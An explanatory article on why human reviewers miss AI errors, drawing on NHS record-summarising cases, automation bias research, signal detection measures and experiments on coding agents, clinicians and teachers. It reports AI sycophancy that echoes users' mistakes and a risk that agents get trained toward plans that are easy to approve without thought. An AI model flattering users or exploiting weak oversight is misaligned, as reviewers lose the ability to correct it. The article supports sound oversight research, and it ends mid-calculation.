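# When human reviewers cannot catch AI errors: the limits of training and the controls that can replace it

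## What does checking an AI's output require of a person?

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it, and can accept, correct or reject it. Such review is common, and often compulsory, where mistakes can have serious consequences. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff who use an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes it up) to check its notes before adding them to a patient's record.

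Having a reviewer does not guarantee effective oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". When reviewers let errors through, organisations usually respond with more training. That is sometimes the right response, depending on which step of the review went wrong.

### The steps of a review

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that the invitation apparently stemmed from a summary in his medical record written by an AI tool named Annie. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath, likely angina, and a diagnosis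 of type 2 diabetes with medicines and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

At the man's general practice, Annie only suggests codes and a summary, and a human reviewer has to go through each document before filing it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that in this case the reviewer had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original instead. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

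In the London summariser case, the reviewer did the part that people usually worry about and made the correction, but lost it at the last click, so the error still reached the record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight into steps, which makes it easier to say where the review failed. The reviewer first needs information that bears on whether the output is right, early enough to use it. The reviewer then has to notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly. Finally, the reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to make the correction, which must be feasible at that moment and take no more time and effort than the job allows.

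A review stops an error only if every step succeeds, so steps that each work fairly well can still give a poor result together. Suppose the necessary evidence reaches the reviewer for 80% of the AI's errors, and the reviewer notices 80% of the discrepancies it reveals, judges 90% of those correctly, and successfully acts on 95% of the correct judgements. The review then stops about 55% of errors. Even a course that taught the reviewer to notice every visible discrepancy would raise that to only about 68%.

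### Automation bias

Much of the writing on failed reviews focuses on failures of noticing and judging, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as the tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with an AI that grew steadily less reliable. Their paper, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, quotes an older and more exact description, in which people use the machine "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". This means they rely on the machine's answer, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for themselves.

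Relying on an AI tool can lead a reviewer to make omission errors, which means missing what the tool did not flag, or commission errors, which means following wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that highlights suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a bleed that is there in the image because the tool highlighted nothing, and a commission error by reporting a bleed because the tool highlighted a harmless shadow, although the image gives good reason to doubt it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, is mainly referring to commission errors when it warns of clinicians who accept an AI's suggestion even against their own judgement.

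Neither form requires laziness. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because people can then rationally shift their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

The term is easy to misuse, though. If one reviewer approves a wrong output without looking, and another looks hard but has nothing to compare it with, the records show an approved error in both cases. An organisation that calls both reviewers biased will send them on the same training course.

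### Measuring a reviewer

The number of errors a reviewer catches is misleading on its own, because someone who flags every output as wrong catches every error without checking anything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore proposed treating the detection of AI errors as a problem for signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study decisions on uncertain evidence. Applied to reviewers, the theory separates how well they can distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they flag an output as wrong.

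Two proportions measure how well a reviewer checks an AI's output. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Measuring both requires a set of wrong and correct outputs, and someone other than the reviewer who knows which is which.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, strong or weak. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags whatever exceeds it. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide, then H and F are enough to work out how far apart the curves lie and where the threshold sits:

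d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

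Discrimination, d', is the distance between the curves. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A reviewer with a negative c tends to flag outputs, and one with a positive c tends to accept them.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two people taking a memory test for faces, and their scores carry over directly to reviewers. The last two rows below apply their rates to 1,000 AI outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

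| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, H | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination, d' | about 2 | about 2 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | about −1 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 42 | 49 |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 950 | 152 | 475 |

Judged by catch rate, B looks like a much better reviewer than A. But on a test with equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs, A would make the right decision 84% of the time and B 74%. According to signal detection theory, they are equally good at telling right from wrong, and B is more suspicious. A course that tells people to trust the AI less may turn a reviewer like A into one like B. Its organisers would see the catch rate rise and might well conclude that the course had taught people to recognise errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, also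 apply signal detection to checking tasks, in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant.

Extra suspicion can still be useful. B's threshold may be the better one where a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to clear up. Choosing a threshold means weighing the harm of missed errors against that of false alarms, and a manager can often change the threshold with an instruction.

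The measures have limits. If a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, the rate is exactly 1 or 0, and z is undefined. This is likely to happen often in practice, because a good AI system makes few errors and a reviewer may see only a handful in a month. Wixted's solution is to count 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5 out of 25. When the "error" is unfairness, someone must also first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues note. Without one, the reviewer's judgment can't be right or wrong.

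### Gaps in skill and structural failures

A low d' shows that a reviewer is not telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but not why. The reviewer may not know what to look for, or the wrong outputs may contain no visible sign of error.

A failure of review is structural if even a fully trained and attentive reviewer would have missed the error, because the job does not provide the evidence, time or knowledge needed to catch it. It is a gap in skill if a better-prepared reviewer would have caught the error with the same documents and in the same time. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction by listing the detectability of errors separately from the overseer's ability to identify them.

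People can learn to spot errors like the false address in the London record, because "Health Hospital" in "Health City" is visible on the page. A reviewer who did not know that AI summaries can contain invented details might take it for a clerical oddity and move on, but a short lesson with a few examples would probably prevent that.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and other conditions. The AI scribe dropped the word "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis. The resulting sentence is fluent and medically ordinary. A reviewer who has only the finished note could not tell that a word is missing, however well trained, because the note reads exactly as it would for a patient who did have the condition.

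If the test result is on the screen beside the note, a reviewer can catch the same error by comparing two lines. Whether a failure is structural therefore depends on the job, including its documents and deadlines. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, an article on machine transcripts of police interviews, cites the objection that people can often second-guess an AI only when it fails obviously. The article responds by proposing that an examiner verify the transcript's content, which assumes that the examiner can listen to the recording.

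Missing time works in the same way as missing evidence. Sterz and colleagues mention the extreme case of an override that is available for a split second, too short for anyone to press the button. Missing knowledge is harder to classify, because training is meant to supply knowledge. A clerk who files hospital letters can learn in a morning to check that the summary and the letter name the same illness, but not to judge whether a cardiologist's reading of the symptoms is sound. If an employer hires clerks for a job that requires that judgement, the failure comes from how the job was set up.

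The signal detection measures make it possible to say how much a structural problem costs. Let e be the share of wrong outputs that carry any sign of error the reviewer could see. The remaining errors look just like correct outputs, so the reviewer flags them at the same rate as correct outputs, which is F. Even a reviewer who catches every visible error then has a catch rate of at most

H = e + (1 − e)F

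If 40% of errors are visible and the reviewer flags 5% of correct outputs, the reviewer can catch at most 43% of errors. A more suspicious reviewer can catch more, but even one who catches every visible error would have to flag half of all correct outputs to reach 70%. Training can bring a reviewer up to the limit, but raising the limit without more false alarms means increasing e, the share of errors that are visible, which depends on what the job lets the reviewer see.

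### What training can supply

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions, each to a degree that suits the context. The first, causal power, is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The second, epistemic access, is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. The third, self-control, is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a tired or bored person may lack. The fourth, fitting intentions, means wanting to do the job properly.

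They also say that training could, in principle, target all four conditions. Their table lists sixteen factors in the design of the system, the individual and the workplace that help or hinder oversight, and training is the only one with an entry under every condition. This is a weaker argument for training, the usual remedy, than it first appears, because a factor can contribute to a condition without being able to meet it, as their own examples show.

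Training can improve causal power by teaching someone to use the controls faster or better, but it cannot add a missing stop button or give a junior employee permission to overrule the system. It can improve epistemic access a good deal by showing people typical errors and explaining how the system fails, though it cannot supply a test result that the reviewer never receives. On self-control, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people can learn to recognise earlier when their attention is slipping. That is useful, but it does not make the work less dull. Their example of a hard case is monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander.

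Intentions are the least obvious case. Training can teach reviewers what the role demands, which some do not know, but it does little about a conflict built into the role. For example, a personnel manager may have to hire the candidates who look best on paper and also correct an AI's unfairness to the others. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, starts from the same four conditions and includes time, resources and clear roles in what the setting must provide.

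All four conditions are necessary, so a course that strengthens three may achieve very little if the fourth is missing. How much real courses achieve has to be measured in experiments.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of the four conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person without epistemic access to an error is not morally responsible for missing it. On that view, a clinician who could not have known about the missing "null" is not to blame for it. NHS England's guidance nonetheless makes the people who use a scribe responsible for keeping the record correct.

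## Why do competent reviewers miss AI errors?

A reviewer who knows the subject and wants to do the job properly can still approve a wrong output. Some causes lie in the reviewer, and training may address those, but others lie in the job itself.

One recent experiment bears on several of the causes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits program code on its own. Each person had six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two, it left a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

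Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They handed over faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Missing evidence

When the AI scribe dropped the word "null", nothing in the finished note showed the error, so a reviewer who had only the note could not catch it. Participants in the coding tasks had a better chance because they had the code and the requirements and could run any test, but they had to think of the right one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

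Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. Their counts account for all 43 misses:

| Where the attempt stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory test | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

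In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. Most of these people had checked something, which may be why they felt so sure. The cause here is mainly the reviewer, since a better-prepared person could have run the revealing test in the same session. The set-up also contributed, because a passed test looks like a reason to stop checking. One participant explained that the solution seemed correct once the tests passed.

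As AI systems work for longer and more independently, the way the review job is set up accounts for more of the errors that reviewers miss. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer who receives only the final answer doesn't see that evidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs. However, an AI model made those judgements, and the study had no human annotators to compare it with.

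Giving the reviewer the whole log does not solve the problem either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes such logs as long, dense and produced faster than a person can follow. The software developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked. The most visible part of their oversight was reviewing the result afterwards.

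### Missing knowledge

In the coding experiment, people who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An employer who has to choose should probably prefer a reviewer who knows the subject to one who is used to AI.

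The less experienced participants were not proportionately less confident. One of them knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. With an agent, people can produce work that they could not have written and cannot judge, and nothing in the process forces them to notice that they cannot judge it.

Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.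 Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be due to chance.

Knowledge is a characteristic of the reviewer, but the kind that protected those readers takes years to acquire. In the short run, an organisation can change what its reviewers know mostly by choosing different reviewers.

### Too little time

If one reviewer has to approve 400 AI outputs in an eight-hour shift, they have 72 seconds for each. A real check might take six minutes, because the reviewer has to open the source, compare it with the output and look up anything doubtful. At that rate, they can check only 80 outputs in the shift, even without a break. Either the other 320 go through unchecked, or the reviewer skims all 400.

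Suppose also that two of the 400 outputs are wrong and that the reviewer has no clue which 80 to check carefully. On about 64% of shifts, neither wrong output will get a real check. By the earlier formula for the highest possible catch rate, a reviewer who can see only 20% of the errors and has a 10% false alarm rate can catch at most 28% of them.

Here, reviewers miss errors almost entirely because the job gives them too little time. A course might teach a reviewer to do a check in five minutes, which would raise the number of checks from 80 to 96, but the organisation would need five reviewers to cover the whole queue at the original pace.

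People also stop early even when nobody is hurrying them. Participants in the coding experiment could move on once the test passed and they were satisfied. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on each silent defect they resolved and 5.8 minutes on each one they missed. This does not prove that more time would have helped them catch more defects, because the 10.8 minutes include repairs. But one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, several said they also checked less when the stakes seemed low, and when they were under a deadline.

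### Rare errors

In the same queue of 400 outputs, 398 are correct. A reviewer who wrongly flags 10% of those raises about 40 false flags. Even if the reviewer catches both errors, only 2 of the 42 flags are right, and the people who receive them will soon expect any flag to be wrong. If each flag takes six minutes to settle, the flags add more than four hours to the review.

The reviewer can cut the false flags by becoming less suspicious, and signal detection theory gives the price. Take a reviewer with a discrimination, d', of 2, which is the same as that of reviewers A and B in the earlier example. There are 199 correct outputs for every wrong one. To make as few wrong decisions as possible, this reviewer should flag an output only if the impression it gives is at least 199 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With two bell curves of equal width, that puts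 the threshold at

c = ln(199) / d' ≈ 2.65

where ln is the natural logarithm. The false flags almost disappear, but the catch rate drops to 5%. So a capable person who simply tries to be right as often as possible will approve about 95% of the errors and still make the right decision on 99.5% of outputs.

The best threshold is very different if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful, c should be about 0.34, which gives a catch rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 9%. A reviewer using that threshold raises about 36 false flags per shift, close to the 40 in the first calculation. An organisation that wants reviewers to work this way has to tell them so and accept the false flags.

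People don't calculate a threshold like this, but they seem to drift toward the same behavior. One of the 12 users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In their experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people. Across all the tasks, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The researchers therefore call the result suggestive. If alertness does fade that fast, a reviewer who meets one error in 200 outputs will hardly ever be alert when it comes.

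Catch rates from the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to catch rates at work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined how a high share of cancers affects radiologists, using a test set with one cancer for every healthy case. In a large Swedish screening trial described in Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, or 1 in 200, the same rate as the errors in the queue.

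Competent reviewers miss AI errors partly because the job involves so few of them. Errors are rare because the AI is good, and each improvement to the AI leaves fewer errors in total but makes the reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

### Deference to the machine

Reviewers sometimes adopt a machine's wrong answer when they would have given the right one alone. An early and much-cited study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), demonstrated this by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

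Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The study is a limited guide to practice because its system was wrong in 30% of cases, which is much worse than any system a hospital would knowingly buy. It also compared mammograms that came with right advice to others that came with wrong advice, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done without the AI.

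#### The heart-sound trial

Schlicker and colleagues did measure unaided performance. Their 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced physicians) classified 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% on the next three sets of ten. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an additional sign of a malfunction.

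Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes the reviewer think first, and the researchers expected it to help.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI's answer was always wrong in the last block, so their catch rate, the share of AI errors they overruled, was also 58%. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a change.

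The most telling result is that the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's stayed about equally accurate through all four blocks (a test for change gave p = 0.44). From the second block onwards, participants' final answers were less accurate than these unaided ones. This suggests that the recordings had not become harder and that participants could still hear what they needed to. With 24 people and ten recordings per block, the test could have missed a modest dip, but a lack of evidence or knowledge does not look like the main reason for the fall in final accuracy.

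The trial found no evidence that recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer protects reviewers. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Those who judged first abandoned their own answers for wrong ones often enough to end up close to the 50% expected from guessing. This does not show that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 members and the two groups did not differ across the trial as a whole.

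Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants gave way because, having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, they may have blamed themselves for the disagreements. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop until the fourth.

They also list several limits on the result:

- Participants worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information.
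- The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order, so the effect of the order itself could have played a part. Real faults may be subtler, or come and go.
- The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched sound and picture, and the trial cannot separate their effects.
- Over a third of the participants were still students, although the results held when the researchers took experience into account.

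They expect fatigue and time pressure to make the task harder in a real clinic.

Training may not correct this deference, because the participants based their trust on a figure they were given, and nobody told them when it stopped being true. Someone who hears ten heart sounds can't easily tell that a system's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better able to detect such a drop because they can follow results across many patients.

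#### The same wrong mark under two labels

People might defer to a colleague as easily as to a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this by keeping the error the same and changing only its supposed source. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair mark was 2. A list showed whether each answer was right or wrong, so every teacher had the evidence needed to spot the error. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

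| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

With the harsh mark, the results under the two labels differed by 0.30 points after adjustment for differences among the teachers, or 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. With the lenient mark, there was no statistically significant difference. The teachers therefore deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the AI was too strict.

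Megalokonomou offered an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper supports this with an analysis that links most of the effect to how able the teachers thought the marker was. That evidence is weak, because the teachers gave those ratings after marking the work, and in both versions they rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's. The asymmetry may also be specific to school marks. In experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found no sign that the type of error affected their willingness to follow the AI.

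Teachers ended up well off the fair mark even when they believed that the suggested mark came from a colleague rather than an AI. The suggestion was three points off, and their marks were still off by an average of 1.4 points in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. About half of the error or more therefore remained after a review in which the right answer was on the page. The AI label added 0.3 points. The experiment had no version without a suggested mark, and some teachers may have had their own views on what the work deserved, so the exact effect of the suggestion is unknown. But Goulas and colleagues also describe the teachers as strongly anchored to it. A course that teaches people to distrust AI would address the effect of the label, which is the smaller part of this problem.

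The extra deference to the harsh AI mark was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that confidence with technology protects a reviewer. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Fatigue and skills lost through disuse

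The experiments above each tested their participants on a single occasion. Reviewing a machine's work for months or years may also erode the reviewer's skills. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic version of this argument about operators in industrial plants, who watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. They need diagnostic skill to find the fault and manual skill to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and operators don't use them while they only watch. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay that applies the argument to people who check the output of language models, quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced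 one.

Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, and add a second problem that sets in much sooner. An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and after enough requests users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the agent also takes over work, such as looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, that used to keep users practiced in the skills they need to judge it.

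Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including their approval. A tired user approves a plan that is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training may push the system towards plans that are easy to approve without thought, which makes the next review even weaker. They present this as a risk that follows from how developers build such systems, but do not measure it.

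Approval fatigue comes mostly from the job, because whoever designs the agent decides how often it interrupts the reviewer. Rest should relieve the fatigue. The job also causes reviewers to lose skill, but this is a change in the reviewer that rest will not reverse.

The evidence for lost skill is still thin. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, one study found that the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. The study compared rates before and after, so other changes over the same period could explain some or all of the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further study. The study also measured how well doctors find adenomas themselves, and their ability to notice an AI's mistakes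 might decline faster or more slowly.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but reply that reading explanations takes the same attention that fatigue wears down, and that explanations can increase unearned trust in the system. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this, and that part of the training meant to align AI relies on the preferences of the same tired people.

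The first of these replies shows why adapting is hard, but the coding experiment offers some evidence that people can do it. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before that point and 51% afterwards. They checked about as often as before, but they aimed their checks better and more often understood the results. Practice may account for part of the gain, and their confidence matched their performance hardly any better than before. Still, they improved within one session after learning what they had missed, and reviewers working through an ordinary queue of approvals don't get that information.

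## What does training improve, and what does it leave unchanged?

People use the word "training" for several different things. A course in general AI literacy explains how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. A warning tells people that the system they are using makes mistakes, and perhaps how often. In practice with failures, people work with a system that makes errors and find out which ones they missed. Instruction in visible signs teaches people to recognise particular marks of error, such as a malformed hand in an AI-generated photograph. The results differ so much that a claim about whether training works means little unless it specifies which kind researchers tested.

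### General AI literacy

Doctors who have been trained in using AI still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the usual medical references and optional recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

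Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

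Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained a planted error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 28 points, and larger among physicians who read the advice. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result depends little on the quality of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The trial shows that the harm persists even after 20 hours of training, but not how much harm the training prevented, because every physician had taken the course. Without it, the 14-point gap might have been 30 points, or it might have been the same.

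In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician would presumably also do worse after hearing the same wrong suggestion from a respected colleague. Qazi and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they compared good and bad advice from the same machine. The Greek marking experiment did vary the source, and it gives the objection some support, since most of the teachers' error also occurred when a colleague was named as the source. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues displayed beside the advice rather than more teaching.

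Studies that compare trained and untrained groups find some benefit from AI literacy training. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with exercises in judging and improving the models' answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

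Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

The workshop had a less certain effect on how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones. Pupils who attended had a d' of 0.53, against 0.28 for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. If so, it strengthened the last step of the review. However, the school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

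People who have learned about AI's limits may still be unable to tell when it is misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. The students apparently knew that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had changed them for the better. Because every student heard the lecture, this study also cannot measure the lecture's effect.

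An AI's advice sometimes repeats the user's own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness for survival in an emergency, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o. Participants who started with more wrong items got advice with more wrong items. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with its user. One group then learned specific ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, while the other got general prompting tips.

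The specific instruction made the AI less likely to put a wrong item at the same rank as the user had, but no less likely to repeat the item somewhere in its list. It also did not improve the participants' final rankings. When a reviewer checks an AI's output by discussing it with the same AI, a reply shaped by the reviewer's mistaken view is poor evidence for that view, even if the reviewer has learned to prompt well.

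Literacy courses are better at changing attitudes, which are also easier to measure. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Afterwards, the participants knew more about ChatGPT than a comparison group did, trusted it less, and were less inclined to ask it the riskier questions. That doesn't mean they would notice a wrong answer. Familiarity with AI may even bring misplaced confidence. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

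### More suspicion, same discrimination

As the comparison of reviewers A and B showed, a catch rate can rise through suspicion alone. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of wrong outputs before a course and 60% after it, while the false alarm rate goes from 10% to 22%. With the formula for discrimination from signal detection theory,

d' before = z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.253 + 1.282 ≈ 1.03

d' after = z(0.60) − z(0.22) = 0.253 + 0.772 ≈ 1.03

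The reviewer tells wrong outputs from correct ones exactly as well as before. Only the threshold has moved, from a response bias, c, of about 0.77 to about 0.26. For 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the change looks like this:

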